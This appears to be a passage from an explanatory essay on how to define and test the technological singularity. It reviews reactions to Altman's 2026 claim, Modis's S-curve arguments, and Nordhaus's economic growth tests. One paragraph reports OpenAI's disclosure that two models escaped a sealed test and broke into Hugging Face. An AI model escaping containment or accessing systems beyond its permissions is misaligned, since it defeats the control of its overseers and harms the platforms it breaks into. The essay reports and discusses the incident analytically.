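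Altman gave no test for the singularity in July, so journalists supplied their own. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible*, the singularity is the moment when AI becomes better than humans at generating results. The Week described a point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement, the only one of the three definitions that resembles Kurzweil's.

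The experts disagreed about whether Altman was right, largely because they applied different tests. Yaniv Romano, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, told The Jerusalem Post that the singularity might have been reached. He took Altman to mean that AI had become better than people at solving problems, and mathematics offered good evidence of that. Romano worried about verification, since models can produce thousands of results that even the best mathematicians would need years to check.

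Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Al Jazeera the opposite answer. His test was whether AI is transforming civilization in ways people cannot control or predict, and he said "We aren't there yet". He preferred the phrase "foothills of the singularity", which Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had used in May.

Altman had spoken days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, said that losing control of an AI was only part of the singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task humans had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

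In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter defined the singularity as machine intelligence that exceeds ours and keeps improving itself, a definition they credit to Vinge. They concluded that today's AI does neither. They pointed out that a finished model cannot change its own internal settings while it runs, and that humans have to start another training run to make a better one. But Good's intelligence explosion requires only that machines design better successors, and AI companies' models already do part of that work.

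Their other argument is that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, so asking which is more intelligent "does not compute". Hanson had objected to Vinge's goldfish analogy on similar grounds. But if their intelligence can't be compared, nobody can say whether machines have passed humans, so the argument counts against the test as much as against Altman.

The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the chief executives who announced the singularity had defined it. He tried several definitions himself and argued that none had been met. People could still switch AI off, had not merged with it, and in his view could still see into the future, and AI fell far short of Good's ultraintelligent machine. His complaint about definitions still holds, but his judgment of AI's ability may be out of date because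 he made it before that autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics.

By December, Altman's view of the singularity was closer to the horizon sense. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the interview, he says the trend is clear but the order of coming events may be very hard to predict. He also said "full" recursive self-improvement was still to come, and he was not confident that it would go well. So the singularity had not arrived by ABC's test, even on Altman's own account.

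Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman wants AI labs to agree on common limits to how fast AI can improve itself. According to Sanders, the limits are meant to ensure that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Altman doesn't think they have to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter. Kurzweil made a similar point in *Fortune* in November, saying that people will soon consider things that would have been impossible for them a year earlier. Both men therefore expect the horizon to move as people become more capable.

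A claim that people have reached this kind of limit would need a test, which Altman's announcements lacked. Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, but the event-horizon sense is easier to measure than most. Forecasters could publish dated predictions about AI every month, and researchers could record how far ahead those predictions still beat a simple extension of the trend. If that range fell from years to weeks, it would be good evidence that the future was becoming harder to predict.

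## Modis's and Nordhaus's tests against growth data

Two of Kurzweil's critics looked for the singularity in ordinary statistics, which don't depend on people's ability to foresee or follow progress. Theodore Modis, who compiled the canonical milestones, asked whether growth is about to level off. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, asked whether economic growth is speeding up.

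In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), Modis complained that Kurzweil neglected precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty. He later gave his own definition of the curve's "knee", which a pure exponential does not have.

### Where an S-curve leaves its exponential

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the claim that every natural growth process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, grows at a rate proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains:

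X = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when X reaches half of it, and a sets the steepness. Long before t₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential Me^(a(t − t₀)). Dividing the exponential by the S-curve gives 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the ceiling that X has reached.

| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the exponential is too high | Growth still to come |
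|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 10% | 11% | 10-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold |
| 20% | 25% | 5-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

Modis puts the knee at 13% of the ceiling at the latest, because a gap of 15% is hard to overlook. Modis, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, sets the lower limit at 10%, on the grounds that a process cannot affect society much before then, just as a seedling that small is still at the mercy of rabbits. Any trend at its knee today would therefore have only a seven- to tenfold increase left. (One of his historical examples is looser. US oil production was at 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses.)

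If progress follows an S-curve, as Modis argues, it could never look infinitely fast. An S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling, where it rises only 2.2 times as fast as at 13% of its ceiling and 2.8 times as fast as at 10%. People who could follow progress at the knee of the curve could probably still follow it at its fastest.

Modis assumes that growth becomes important to society only when it is near its ceiling. But the early Internet became important when it had enough nodes relative to the number of people, which doesn't depend on how large the network could eventually grow. Computing is a clear counterexample. Kurzweil thought in 2005 that information technology was approaching its knee. By his figures, computing power per dollar has since grown 11,200-fold, so by about 2010 it would have used up the tenfold growth that Modis allowed.

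The 15% gap also gives little warning. A quantity at 13% of its ceiling is just under three doublings away from it. If it doubles every year, the S-curve becomes noticeable only about three years before the exponential would have reached the ceiling.

### Modis's forecasts and Kurzweil's reply

Modis found that an S-curve fitted US gross domestic product (GDP) about three times better than an exponential. He concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013, when GDP would be near the midpoint of its curve. If growth was 2% a year at the midpoint, it would fall to about 1.5% by 2026 on the S-curve. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators last updated in July 2026, reports that output growth is still around its historical average.

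His other forecasts have a mixed record. He fitted an S-curve to US data up to 1988 and correctly predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of all deaths in the 1990s. He also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall at 33% of the population, but well over half of the people there are now online. His S-curve for milestones put the next two in 2033 and 2078, so if today's AI counts as a milestone, it came earlier than he forecast.

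In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil wrote that the law of accelerating returns doesn't cover GDP, AIDS or population, because they are not information technologies. He added that the number of Internet users is limited by the number of people, and that transistors per chip belong to a single paradigm. He considered calculations per second per constant dollar the right measure, and said it "has not shown any slow down". His reply answers most of Modis's examples, although recent chip prices suggest that growth in this measure has since slowed too.

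GDP is harder to dismiss, because Kurzweil's 2005 book ties income growth to technology. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* summarizes the book's economics as holding that technical improvement is the main source of productivity growth, and productivity growth is the main source of rising incomes. If technology accelerates, income growth should too. In his reply, Kurzweil gave "a primary definition" of the singularity as a time when people greatly enhance their intellects by merging with technology. That definition doesn't mention speed, so no measure of growth can test it.

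Vinge also commented on the chapter, writing that the critical question is how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach that level. Progress that follows an S-curve could still reach it if the curve's ceiling is high enough.

### Whether a chain of S-curves must be exponential

Kurzweil's main answer to Modis is that each new paradigm starts a new S-curve. Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another, but argues that the chain as a whole follows a larger S-curve. A chain can keep growing or level off, depending on how much each technology adds and how soon it arrives. The table shows five chains that all start at a level of 1.

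| Gain from each new technology | Years each one takes | Level after each of the first four | Growth of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | Exponential |
| 10 units | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 11, 21, 31, 41 | Linear |
| 10 times | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | Slower than exponential |
| 10, 3.2, 1.8, 1.3 times | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 32, 56, 75 | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
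| 10 times | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | Infinite after 20 years |

A chain of technologies produces exponential growth only if each one multiplies the level by about the same factor in about the same time. Kurzweil's record of computing shows roughly this pattern for the twentieth century, but technologies can succeed one another without following it.

Kurzweil takes shorter waits between technologies as evidence of acceleration, while Modis takes them as a sign that the growth process is nearing its end. In Modis's scheme, life cycles are longest in the middle of the process and then shrink, so once they have fallen to 30% of their greatest length, the process is about 87% complete. The size of the gains can show who is right. If each technology still multiplies performance as much as the last, shorter waits mean faster growth, but if the gains are shrinking too, the process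 may be close to finished.

Modis also expects slow periods between S-curves. He forecast a lull of about twenty years for microchips, ending around 2030, but AI chips have recently doubled their performance per dollar about every two years.

Kurzweil estimated in 2012 that computing per dollar was "trillions fold" below its physical limit. A trillionfold increase takes 40 doublings, which would last until 2052 if computing per dollar doubled every year, or until about 2065 if it doubled every sixteen months, the rate he now gives. By his own figures, computing could reach that limit within a decade or two of the singularity.

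Adam Becker, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, calls Kurzweil's chain cherry-picked because it leaves out earlier calculating devices, from the abacus to Charles Babbage's analytical engine. He also points out that new technologies don't have to arrive on schedule. In 2005 Kurzweil expected carbon nanotube circuits to replace flat silicon chips around now, but they have not. Manufacturers now stack silicon in layers, which Kurzweil counts as the start of the next paradigm.

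Becker's best example is the human speed record. For thousands of years it was the speed of a horse, about 35 miles per hour. Trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets then raised it to 24,816 miles per hour, which the crew of Apollo 10 reached in May 1969. From 1830 to 1969, the record doubled about every fifteen years. At that pace it would have passed 300,000 miles per hour by 2025, but when Becker wrote, nobody had beaten Apollo 10. The record had stopped rising after four changes of technology, the same number Kurzweil counts in computing.

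Keeping a chain going can also take more and more effort. Becker cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that chipmakers needed eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep transistor counts doubling every two years. For the whole US economy, research effort has to double every thirteen years to keep income per person growing steadily. Kurzweil can answer that machines will supply the extra effort, as they have begun to do at AI companies. Becker is right that every exponential trend ends, but this counts against a singularity in 2045 only if the computing trend ends before then.

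### How information could take over an economy

Nordhaus first circulated *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in 2015, revised it in 2017 and published it in 2021. He argues that cheap computing alone cannot make economic growth accelerate sharply, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Whether growth accelerates depends on how easily firms can substitute information technology for these inputs.

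Economists measure how easily firms can substitute computing for labor by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use 2.4 times as much computing per worker, so computing's share of their costs rises. If it is 0.8, they use only 1.7 times as much, and the share falls.

In his model, labour and information capital, meaning computers and software, produce all output:

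growth of output = α × (growth of effective capital) + (1 − α) × (growth of labour)

Here α is capital's share of income, and effective capital is capital adjusted for its quality. If the elasticity stays below 1, α shrinks towards zero and even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering. If it stays above 1, α approaches 1. Machines then produce nearly everything, including more machines, and the growth rate becomes

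g = h + b × e^(ht),

where h is the rate at which information technology improves and b is a constant. Because the growth rate itself rises exponentially, output follows a double exponential, the same kind of curve as in Kurzweil's model of computing. Nordhaus calls this growth unbounded, but it is still finite at every date.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant workforce, technology improving by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth looked ordinary for decades, then rose past the top of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose sharply, although workers received a shrinking share of income. He dates the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year, which in the simulation happens when capital's share of income passes 80%.

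### Nordhaus's six tests

| Test | US data up to about 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity above 1? | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Is capital rising faster and faster relative to output? | Falling slowly | Negative |
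| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Rising, especially intellectual property | Positive |
| Do official figures hide rapid productivity growth? | No broad acceleration in industries that use computers | Negative |

If its trend continued, capital's share would be only about 54% in 2045 and would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level on its own trend. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near, although the published version, excerpted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls this a "tentative conclusion".

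The date of 2100 is much less certain than the margin of 20 years suggests. In the model, raising capital's share from 40% to 80% takes a 36-fold increase in effective capital per worker if the elasticity is 2, but nearly an 8,000-fold increase if it is 1.25. If it is exactly 1, the share never changes. Nordhaus could not reliably distinguish the elasticity from 1, so his data are compatible with a singularity much sooner than 2100 or with none at all. A participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that he used a fairly small amount of short-term data.

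### Growth and investment in 2025 and 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests, which it tracks with five indicators, and added seven others, such as real interest rates and electricity generation. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the direction of the effect is unclear. Once machines drive growth, each unit of capital should produce more, so the ratio could fall.

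In July 2026, two of the twelve indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, which are similar to the two tests that gave Nordhaus positive results. However, the lab compares each indicator with its trend level in 2010, so a steady rise can score as strong without any acceleration. Growth in output and productivity was neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

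Economists disagree about the productivity figures. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that a doubling of productivity growth in 2025 marked the start of a "harvest phase", in which investments in AI begin to pay off. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the recent gains to falling working hours and the 1990s boom mainly to rising output. Falling hours could be a sign of automation, but in Nordhaus's model output has to accelerate too.

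AI may not have spread far enough to show up in growth data. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, workers used generative AI in 5.7% of working hours in mid-2025. Even if it had doubled what they produced in those hours, total output would have risen once, by less than 6%. The share has probably grown since.

Software already matters more than that figure suggests. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (*Is Software Eating the World?*, 2026) attribute about half of US labour productivity growth, and half of its acceleration since 2017, to making and using software. They warn that official statistics count many cloud subscriptions as running costs instead of investment, and understate how fast the price of AI is falling. But they find signs that businesses have not reorganized enough to benefit fully, and that tasks that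 AI does not speed up are limiting output.

Investment is the strongest sign that companies expect faster growth. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. They calculate that such spending makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. That gain would be remarkable, but it is less than two doublings, and companies can be wrong about the future.

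### Growth that people can or cannot follow

Even 20% annual growth would not necessarily seem infinitely fast. At that rate, an economy doubles in just under four years. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, and people there could see what was changing. A country could grow even faster by building more of the same houses, power stations and data centres, and anyone could easily understand that growth.

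Progress can also become too fast for people to follow without affecting GDP. Hardly anyone understood OpenAI's mathematical proofs of October 2026, and they added almost nothing to measured output. Nordhaus's tests would not detect a singularity confined to such work.

Slow growth counts against Kurzweil's forecast, since he expected faster technology to make people richer. It doesn't show that his definition is incoherent, because the definition describes what would count as a singularity, whether or not one ever happens.
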